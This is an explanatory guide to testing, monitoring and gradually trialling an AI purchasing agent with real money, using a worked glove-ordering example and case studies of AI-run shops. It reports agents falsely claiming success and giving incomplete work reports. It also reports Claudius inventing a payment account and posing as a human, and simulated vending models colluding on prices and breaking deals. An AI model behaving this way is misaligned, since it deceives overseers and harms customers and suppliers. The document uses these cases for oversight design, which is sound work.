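A company could avoid many of these problems by using the tested workflows that Geambasu and colleagues propose. Such workflows limit the worst outcome. For example, a workflow for booking hotels can't delete files, whatever the model does. Its builders also know the steps, so they can prepare and test a compensating action for each one.

The strictest version rejects any request that doesn't match a workflow. A looser version lets the agent combine several workflows, but the combination may be untested. In the loosest version, the agent improvises when no workflow matches, and the system builds one for future requests, but this doesn't help with the current order.

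The main drawbacks of workflows are their rigidity and the work they require. Someone has to update them when suppliers change their websites, and the agent may pick the wrong workflow. Attackers could also plant a malicious workflow in a shared library used by many companies. Geambasu and colleagues acknowledge these problems. Their paper presents no experiment, so it remains unproven that enough requests are similar to justify that work.

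Suppose 1,600 of the example company's 2,000 monthly orders are repeat orders, and a workflow that costs $1,200 to build would halve failures on those orders. If the agent is 99.5% reliable per action, the workflow saves about $2,800 a month and pays for itself in two weeks. At 99.9%, it saves about $570 a month and pays for itself in two months. More reliable agents therefore weaken the financial case for workflows, but they don't weaken the argument about worst outcomes.

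Chang and Geng offer a compromise in which the agent may propose anything, but fixed software decides what takes effect. They had four language models make 80 proposals, half of them repairs to plans already under way. The software accepted 24 of the 40 repairs and rejected the rest, and nothing that broke its rules took effect. In a separate test, the system could process 5% to 7% fewer transactions with these checks running. The checks catch only hazards that someone has written a rule for, so an improvised order for latex gloves goes through if no rule mentions the material.

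The purchasing agent can follow a tested workflow from start to finish for repeat orders. For an unusual request, it can improvise while filling the basket, because it can still empty the basket afterwards. Fixed software can then check the order and handle the payment.

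## Monitoring agents in operation

The example company's limits and checks stop only the failures that somebody anticipated. To find the others before losses grow, the company has to compare the agent's records with what actually happened.

### Why "order placed" proves little

Agents often report success when they have failed. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examined 125 failed tasks by a system that operates ordinary programs through the screen, and found that the system had reported success in 111 of them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, among agents that signal when they have finished, such false reports made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. AI judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion, so a second model that reads the agent's message adds little protection.

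Many false reports are partly true. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to search again to see everything. It had changed the default, but the search page still requested 100 results. Similarly, a purchasing agent could fill the basket correctly and then report an order that the supplier never received.

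Accurate reports also leave a lot out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared how accurately an observer answered the same questions about a task's state when given either the full record of the run or only the agent's reports. Answers based on the reports were 40.7 percentage points less accurate. The gap was 34.8 points for 30 repairs that had passed hidden tests.

### What to record

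The company already keeps the request, trace and payment record of each order in case of a dispute. Monitoring needs the same material in a form that software can search and compare:

| Record | In the glove order | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The manager's message and signed form | Whether the basket was right |
| Versions | The agent, model, tools and standing rules in use | Whether failures began with an update |
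| Tool calls and results | "Set quantity to six", and the page that came back | Where an error entered |
| Approvals and permission checks | Who approved, when, and what the screen showed | Whether a safeguard failed or never ran |
| Cost | Tokens and tool fees | Whether the run got stuck |
| Outside effects | The supplier's order number and the card charge | Whether the order exists |

In their work on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues add that the log should link each run to any later recovery, the severity of any failure and the correction that followed. They also want a count of how much work the agent did, because 20 failures in 2,000 orders is much better than 20 in 200.

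OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for recording software activity, has conventions for AI agents. Software records each operation as a span, a timed entry that can contain other spans. For example, a glove order that took 13 model calls and 12 tool calls would be one span containing a span for each call. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's version, token counts, errors, and both the model the company requested and the model that generated the response.

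The default settings record too little for purchasing. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software does not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the company switches this on, and the details of tool calls are optional too. The trace would show that the agent submitted an order at 10:04 but not whether it was for 8 boxes or 800. This default is sensible because the text is bulky and often sensitive. For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

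The company will also need some fields of its own, because as of April 2026 the conventions for agent runs and tool calls had none for a person's approval or a supplier's order number. The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release by 21 August.

### Comparing the records

Reconciliation compares the agent's record with records that the agent can't change. Four failures show why the company needs more than one of these:

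| | Agent's record | Card account | Supplier's order list | Goods received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate order | One order | Two charges | Two orders | 12 boxes |
| Payment missing from the books | Nothing | $150 | One order | Six boxes |
| False report of success | One order | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Wrong gloves | Six nitrile | $150 | Six latex | Six latex |

The card account reveals the first three but not the latex gloves, because the amount is right. The supplier's list reveals the gloves too, provided the supplier describes its goods correctly. If the supplier lists latex gloves as nitrile, only someone who opens the parcel will know. Whoever receives the goods should therefore record the product and quantity from the box, not from the purchase order.

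The records also arrive at different times. A card provider can usually send an alert within minutes, but the final charge may take days to appear, and the gloves may take even longer to arrive. The software should compare each record as it arrives and raise a query only when a record is overdue.

Matching charges to orders by amount works badly when many orders cost the same. A purchase order number on the invoice is better, and a single-use card number for each order ties every charge to one purchase. The software that reads the supplier's order list should have its own login, without permission to buy. If the agent fetches the list, the comparison is no longer an independent check on the agent.

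Some mismatches will be innocent, such as a supplier charging separately for two parcels. If 3% of orders each need five minutes of human review, the work takes five hours a month and costs $180.

### How delay turns into loss

Suppose a fault makes the agent place three duplicate orders a minute at $150 each, for a total of $450 a minute. An alarm after five minutes limits the spending to $2,250. With only a daily check, the agent could spend $648,000 before anyone notices.

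The spending doesn't stop when the alarm sounds. Someone has to read it and halt the agent. Even then, payments may be waiting in a queue, or a second copy of the agent may still be running. The company can cut these off by revoking the agent's credentials, but some services continue to accept an access token until it expires. A slow response might look like this:

| Event | Minutes since the fault began | Spent on duplicates |
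|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds | 5 | $2,250 |
| An employee halts the agent | 15 | $6,750 |
| The card and supplier logins stop working | 30 | $13,500 |

If the halt works completely, the loss ends at $6,750. If it misses a second copy of the agent, duplicates continue until minute 30. A circuit breaker that halts the agent automatically would save the ten minutes it takes someone to react. The company should time all three stages in a drill, including how long a revoked card or login continues to work.

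The $648,000 figure assumes no spending limit. The company's $18,000 daily limit would stop the duplicates after 40 minutes at most, which is a good reason to have both a limit and an alarm.

Faults that lose money slowly need a different kind of monitoring. If the agent buys the wrong gloves twice a day, losing $60 each time, finding out within five minutes instead of a day saves almost nothing. But if nobody notices for three months, or 63 working days, the company loses about $7,600.

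### Signals and false alarms

| Signal | What a change may mean | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same supplier, item and quantity again within an hour | Duplicate orders | Two departments may want the same gloves |
| Model cost per completed order | Loops, or more runs that fail | Prices and models change too |
| Refusals by suppliers, the card issuer or the company's own checks | A blocked website, an expired card, or an agent exceeding its permissions | The causes look alike in a total |
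| Refunds and returns | Wrong or unwanted goods | They arrive days or weeks late |
| Orders passed to a person | Harder requests, or a tool that no longer works | A fall can be bad news too |

The cost measure should divide the cost of all runs, including failed ones, by the number of completed orders. The agent normally costs about $0.53 an order. If a tenth of its runs got stuck and reached the $4 cap, the cost per completed order would rise to about $0.97, even though the other nine-tenths still looked normal.

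A sudden fall in referrals also deserves attention. If about 40 orders a month normally exceed the $700 review threshold but only five reach a reviewer one month, the rule may have stopped working.

A sensitive alarm catches slow faults sooner but also goes off more often without cause. The company's 95 daily orders come to about one every five minutes over an eight-hour day. Assume they arrive at random, and that software counts the orders in each five-minute period. The table compares three thresholds against a slower fault that adds one duplicate every two minutes:

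| Alarm if a period has at least | False alarms | Average time to catch the slower fault | Spent on duplicates by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 orders | 7 a month | 18 minutes | $1,400 |
| 7 orders | 1 in six months | 77 minutes | $5,700 |
| 10 orders | Almost never | Over three working days | A daily check would find it first |

All three thresholds would nearly always catch the faster fault within one full period. If checking a false alarm takes ten minutes and costs $6, the lowest threshold costs about $43 a month more than the middle one. It saves about $4,300 each time the slower fault occurs, so it pays for itself if that fault occurs at least once every eight years.

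Real orders bunch together, for example on Monday mornings, so the company should set the threshold from its own records. It can also count only orders that repeat the same item from the same supplier, which would remove most false alarms without delaying the alarm for duplicates.

### How many orders to check at random

Alarms miss failures that look ordinary, so someone should also check completed orders at random. As in testing before deployment, if 1% of orders are wrong, about 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At $3 each, 300 checks a month cost $900. If the reviewer recognises only 90% of the wrong orders, the company needs about 330 checks for the same chance. Finding a fault that affects only 0.1% of orders with that probability would take more checks than there are orders in a month.

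The sample must be random and include runs that ended early. An agent must not choose it, and neither should a manager who tends to pick expensive orders. The company can also check large orders and new suppliers, but it should keep those results separate because they don't represent the other orders. For each order in the sample, the reviewer should compare the request with the goods delivered.

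Finding one error doesn't show how common errors are. If the reviewer finds 3 in 300 orders, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. That range includes the company's limit of 1.25%, so the result doesn't show whether the agent is within the limit. Eight or more errors would be a reason to stop and retest, because an agent exactly at the limit would produce that many less than 5% of the time.

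Spreading the checks over the month shortens the delay in spotting faults. If the company checks about 14 orders a day and a new fault affects a tenth of orders, it has a 77% chance of spotting the fault on the first day.

### Which step went wrong

People are fairly good at judging whether a run failed. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether agents had completed tasks that spanned several computer programs. They agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.77 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

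Agreement about which step caused a failure is usually lower. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports a chance-corrected score of 0.73 for coding runs, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports 0.64 on a similar measure for teams of agents. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people each labelled the same 110 long coding runs, and in 24 of those runs no two of them chose the same step.

Finding the step that caused a failure is also slow. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic method at the time found the right step in only 14.2% of cases.

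Newer models do better on the same collection, called Who&When. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models named the same step as the experts in 43% to 52% of short traces, which averaged 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of longer ones, which averaged 29. A glove order, with 12 actions, is closer in length to the short traces. Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 long traces, so small differences between the models mean little.

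These scores measure agreement with people, who may have picked the wrong step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted a coding agent many times from different points in each of 47 failed runs and measured how often it succeeded. If a step caused the failure, the success rate should drop after it.

Four OpenAI models then read the runs and named the first mistake. At 66% of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success hadn't dropped, and only 7 of 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop. The newest two, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs that the researchers had mixed in. These two agreed in 52 of 57 runs, so agreement between related models is weak evidence that their answers are correct.

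A human annotator flagged only 1 of the 10 successful runs. But half of the steps this person blamed that the researchers could test showed no drop in the chance of success. Failures are hard to trace partly because many have no single cause. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps. The largest drop usually came early, often when the agent had only read something and formed a wrong idea. Even the restart method has trouble with gradual declines, and in simulations it found the exact step only 28% of the time. The study covers software repair by one family of models, and purchasing errors may be easier to trace.

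In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,800 tasks across ten websites they had built, including shops. Software behind each site recorded which items the agent opened and what information it saw. The researchers compared failed and successful runs of the same task to find the last point they had in common. After that point, the agent took a wrong turn in some failed runs, while in others it acted too early or carried on when it should have finished.

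For most of the six agents, the most common mistake was opening the wrong item's page. Agents that acted too early had most often skipped opening an item's page or looking elsewhere on the site. Skipping the item's page matters for gloves because search results may not mention the material. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item in 91.0% of tasks and then completed 93.7% of those correctly. The content of the test sites doesn't change as it does on real sites, but the company can compare a failed order with an earlier successful one for the same product in the same way.

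The reviewer can also work backwards, as the annotators for *CodeTracer* did. Latex gloves were in the parcel, on the confirmation and in the basket, and the agent had opened the latex page at action 4. To test whether that action caused the failure, the company can restart the agent on a copy of the site, ten times from just before the action and ten times from just after it. This costs less than $10 in model use. If nine of the earlier restarts succeed and only one of the later ones does, action 4 fairly clearly caused the failure.

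AI models are still useful for sorting traces and suggesting where to look. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads OpenTelemetry records and lets people and models label the same steps. But the company shouldn't let a model decide where a failed run restarts. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting at the best measured point would raise success from 44% to 57%, while restarting where the AI judges suggested would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

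### When something changes without notice

The company can schedule a retest when it changes the agent itself, but other changes may come without notice. A model provider may update a model without changing its name, a supplier may redesign a page, and a tool may start returning prices in cents instead of dollars. Pan and colleagues list errors on fixed test cases, longer runs and sudden increases in tool errors among the warning signs.

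The company could run 20 fixed test orders every day on its copies of suppliers' websites, at a cost of about $220 a month. If a change made a tenth of such orders fail, the tests would have an 88% chance of revealing it on the first day. Together with the weekly runs on live sites, which stop before payment, they also help to locate the change:

| What the company sees | Likely cause | What to retest |
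|---|---|---|
| Orders fail on both copies and live sites | The model or a shared tool changed | The full set of past orders |
| Orders fail on one live site only | The supplier changed its website | That supplier's orders, after updating the copy |
| The model that answered isn't the one requested | The provider substituted another version | The full set, before more unsupervised buying |
| One tool returns more errors or unfamiliar values | The tool changed | Every task that uses it |
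| Many requests resemble nothing in the test set | The work changed | New test orders of that kind |

While the company investigates a serious change, the agent can keep filling baskets but leave payment to a person. A clean result from the 20 orders doesn't rule out a fault in products they don't include, so the company should replace a few of the orders each month.

### After an incident

Reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), which Pan and colleagues apply to AI. For the duplicate orders, the company would first save the traces and credential logs, then write a timeline from the first duplicate to the last. If the alarm went unread for 10 of the 30 minutes and the logins kept working for another 15, improving the alarm would save at most five minutes.

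The review should also establish why each safeguard missed the fault, and make one person responsible for each correction. If the payment software accepted a new idempotency key for every retry, the review should record that as well as the model's mistake. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking missed serious failures, the burden of false alarms, the time to detect and contain a failure, and the share of unsafe actions stopped before they had an outside effect.

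The company also needs evidence that a correction worked. If it finds 12 duplicates in the 2,000 orders before a fix and 5 in the 2,000 after it, the fix may still have done nothing, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. If the 5 came from only 1,000 orders, the rate would have fallen only from 0.6% to 0.5%. A quicker test is to recreate the original fault on the copy and check that the agent places one order and that the alarm sounds when a tester forces a second.

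## Starting with a limited trial with real money

The runs on live websites stop once the basket is full, before payment, so they can't test whether the purchasing agent pays correctly. Only real payments can test that, and the company can start with few enough that it can afford the losses if some go wrong. At first, the agent proposes orders and people pay for them. The agent then completes a small share of orders alone, and the company increases that share as it gathers evidence that the agent pays correctly.

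### From proposals to full use

| Stage | What the agent does | Most it can spend in a month | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Fills 300 baskets; a person checks each one and pays | Nothing | The agent has passed its tests on past orders and live sites | 8 or more baskets are wrong |
| Small trial | Completes 100 orders a month (5%), each up to $200 | $20,000 | Fewer than 8 baskets were wrong, and each spending limit has refused a test payment | 4 or more orders fail |
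| Wider trial | Completes 400 orders a month (20%), each up to $200 | $80,000 | At most 2 of the 100 orders failed | 10 or more orders fail in a month |
| Full use | Completes all orders up to $200; the company then raises the limit in steps | $330,000, the limit on the card account | At most 1 of the first 500 real orders failed, or at most 5 of the first 900 | 8 or more of 300 random checks find an error |

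An agent that fails on exactly 1.25% of orders, the company's limit, would have less than a 5% chance of reaching each of these stopping points. Some events, such as a duplicate payment or a payment to an unapproved seller, should halt the agent regardless of how many orders have failed.

The proposal stage can pay for itself. If an employee takes five minutes to check the agent's basket and two to pay, the labor costs $4.20, compared with $6 for placing the order by hand. But people tend to approve proposals without checking them carefully, so for a sample of perhaps 50 orders, a second employee should work out the right basket from the manager's request without seeing the agent's version.

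In the small trial, software should pick the orders at random, because a manager might give the agent the easy ones. At a failure rate of 1.25%, the expected loss is only about $75 a month. The $20,000 maximum holds only if the agent can't place extra orders, so the card account needs its own monthly limit of $20,000. With about five orders a day, a daily limit of $1,500 would stop excess orders much sooner.

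The company should count a refused payment as a failed order. If the agent tries to buy 800 boxes of gloves and the card issuer refuses the charge, nobody loses money, but the same mistake could be expensive once the spending limit is higher. The company also shouldn't raise the limit and the agent's share of orders in the same month, because if failures increased, it couldn't tell which change was responsible.

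Halting the agent also requires enough staff to take over its work. During the wider trial, a halt adds about 19 orders a day to their workload, or three hours of work. At full use it adds 95, enough to occupy two people full time.

### What a month without failures proves

If none of the 100 orders fails, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, by the same rule that sets the length of tests before deployment. At full use, that would mean 60 failures a month and a loss of $3,600, more than twice what the company accepts. With 400 orders, it would mean 12 failures and $720. A clean month therefore justifies the wider trial but not full use. The condition for moving on is

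orders next month × highest plausible failure rate × $60 ≤ $1,500

If two of 100 orders fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6.2%, and the company could lose about $1,490 on 400 orders. If three fail, the loss could exceed $1,500, so the company should repeat the small trial.

A trial of 100 orders is likely to reveal common faults. If the finance system mishandled 1 real receipt in 20, the trial would have a 99% chance of including at least one mishandled receipt. A fault that affects 1 order in 1,000 would probably not appear, so the spending limits have to stay in place after the trial.

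Full use requires stronger evidence. The company can check the total number of failures after 500 real orders, which takes two months, and again after 900. It must choose both points in advance. An agent that fails on 1.25% of orders, exactly at the limit, has less than a 5% chance of passing at least one check, while an agent that fails on 0.5% has about a 70% chance. An agent that passes neither check can stay at 400 orders a month while the company looks for the cause. The count restarts if the company changes the model or its instructions.

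### Project Vend

Some of the best-documented trials with real money put an agent in charge of a small shop. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI safety by letting agents run businesses, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices, chat with customers and order stock. Andon Labs acted as the shop's wholesaler and restocked it.

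The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The agent quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and the steepest fall in the shop's value came after it bought a lot of metal cubes, which it priced below what it had paid. It gave discounts to customers who pressed for them, and after announcing an end to discount codes, it offered them again within days. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

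In one failure that few testers would have planned for, the agent began claiming overnight to be a person, and in the morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out what triggered this. A company running a trial should also halt its agent for behavior that nobody can explain, even if every order so far has been correct.

By December the shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks and had opened branches in New York and London, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes. Anthropic had switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had changed the agent's tools and procedures:

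| Change | Purpose or result |
|---|---|
| Stock records always show what each item cost | Intended to prevent sales at a loss |
| Customers can pay before the agent orders | Less risk of buying goods that nobody pays for |
| The agent checks costs and delivery times before it quotes | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| A separate agent handles custom clothing and gifts | Many of these products made a decent profit |
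| Another agent acts as chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits |

Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. It gives the chief executive agent little credit, because that agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

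The results don't show how much each change contributed, since the models improved at the same time and Anthropic's employees had tired of pressing for discounts. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts how less friendly customers, Wall Street Journal reporters testing a machine, talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. A purchasing trial may likewise look good until sellers realise they are dealing with an agent. Before the wider trial, an employee posing as a supplier should try to talk the agent into buying a more expensive product, with payment blocked.

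An employee also stopped the two agents from agreeing a fixed price for onions months ahead, by pointing out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Even in the second phase, Anthropic did not let the shopkeeping agent pay suppliers itself, so that it would always check with a person before buying. The improved results therefore come from an arrangement closer to the proposal stage than to full use.

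### A shop and a café

In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the vending project grew into whole businesses within a year. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock of books, candles and games, set the prices and hired the staff.

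Andon Market opened in April 2026. Within two weeks it had scheduling problems and had placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The agent forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After five months the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of tokens, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. These figures don't separate the cost of opening the shop from its running losses.

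Luna also forgot an attendance policy it had written. For months it warned a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts and arranged extra training, but it took no contractual action. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy. People at Andon Labs, which formally employs the staff, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

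Accounts differ on how much Luna does alone. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, states that the agent makes most of its daily decisions without human input. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still rubber-stamp its decisions. Employees also catch some of its mistakes. Luna has repeatedly asked a clerk to remove a loose coaster that is really a built-in electrical cover, and the clerk sometimes ignores instructions that would leave the sales floor unattended. If employees quietly correct a purchasing agent in the same way, its record will overstate its reliability, so the company needs to log every correction.

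Mona, the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, made mistakes that involved purchasing much more directly. The café opened in mid-April 2026, and Mona runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists orders for 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Andon Labs suspects that records of earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model could process at one time.

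By May the café had taken in more than $5,700 in sales, and less than $5,000 of its budget of over $21,000 remained. Much of the money had gone to one-time set-up costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). In November the café was still unprofitable. It had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

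### Simulated profits

Before these trials, Andon Labs had built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the business runs for a simulated year with dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, and the score is an average over five runs. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

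In a version reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could e-mail one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition probably lowered the balances, so this result isn't directly comparable with the $63,000.

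The models also began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had reported that Claude Fable 5 misbehaved in the simulation and found ways to justify it, after the earlier Opus 4.8 had shown some improvement. A company that judges its purchasing agent only by the money it saves could miss similar conduct, such as lying to one supplier about another's quote. During the trial, someone should read the agent's messages to suppliers as well as check its orders.

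Agents have made money in the simulation while the shop and the café have lost it, but this doesn't measure the gap between simulated and real business, because the August test used different models and a vending machine is simpler than a shop or a café. The simulated machines stood on a busy San Francisco street. Andon Market also has a good location for passing trade, but the SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers. A simulation can test whether an agent manages stock and cash sensibly, but it is weaker evidence about whether real people want what the agent has chosen to sell.

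### From one shop to 2,000 orders

A shop's losses don't show that its agent would be bad at purchasing. Many new shops lose money under human managers, and Andon Labs had no matching human-run shop to compare with. Luna and Mona also had to decide what to sell and attract customers over several months, while the example purchasing agent fills a specific request in 12 actions. A café with ten sales a day has little revenue to cover its agent's tokens, but the purchasing agent uses about $0.53 of tokens on a $150 order, or 0.4%.

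One shop can show that a type of failure happens, but not how often it would happen across thousands of orders. The café's 3,000 gloves are a useful warning because the purchasing agent starts each order with no memory of earlier ones. Unless it checks recent purchases in the finance system, it may not detect that another run bought the same gloves the day before.

A small trial will rarely reveal this fault. If software assigns 5% of orders to the agent at random, two related requests will both reach it only 1 time in 400. At 20%, both will reach it 1 time in 25, and at full use, every time. In the wider trial, the company should therefore give the agent all orders up to $200 from a few randomly chosen departments, instead of orders scattered across the business. But failures within a department may share a cause, so 400 such orders are weaker evidence about the overall failure rate than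 400 scattered ones. If several failures come from one department, the company should extend the trial to others before moving to full use.
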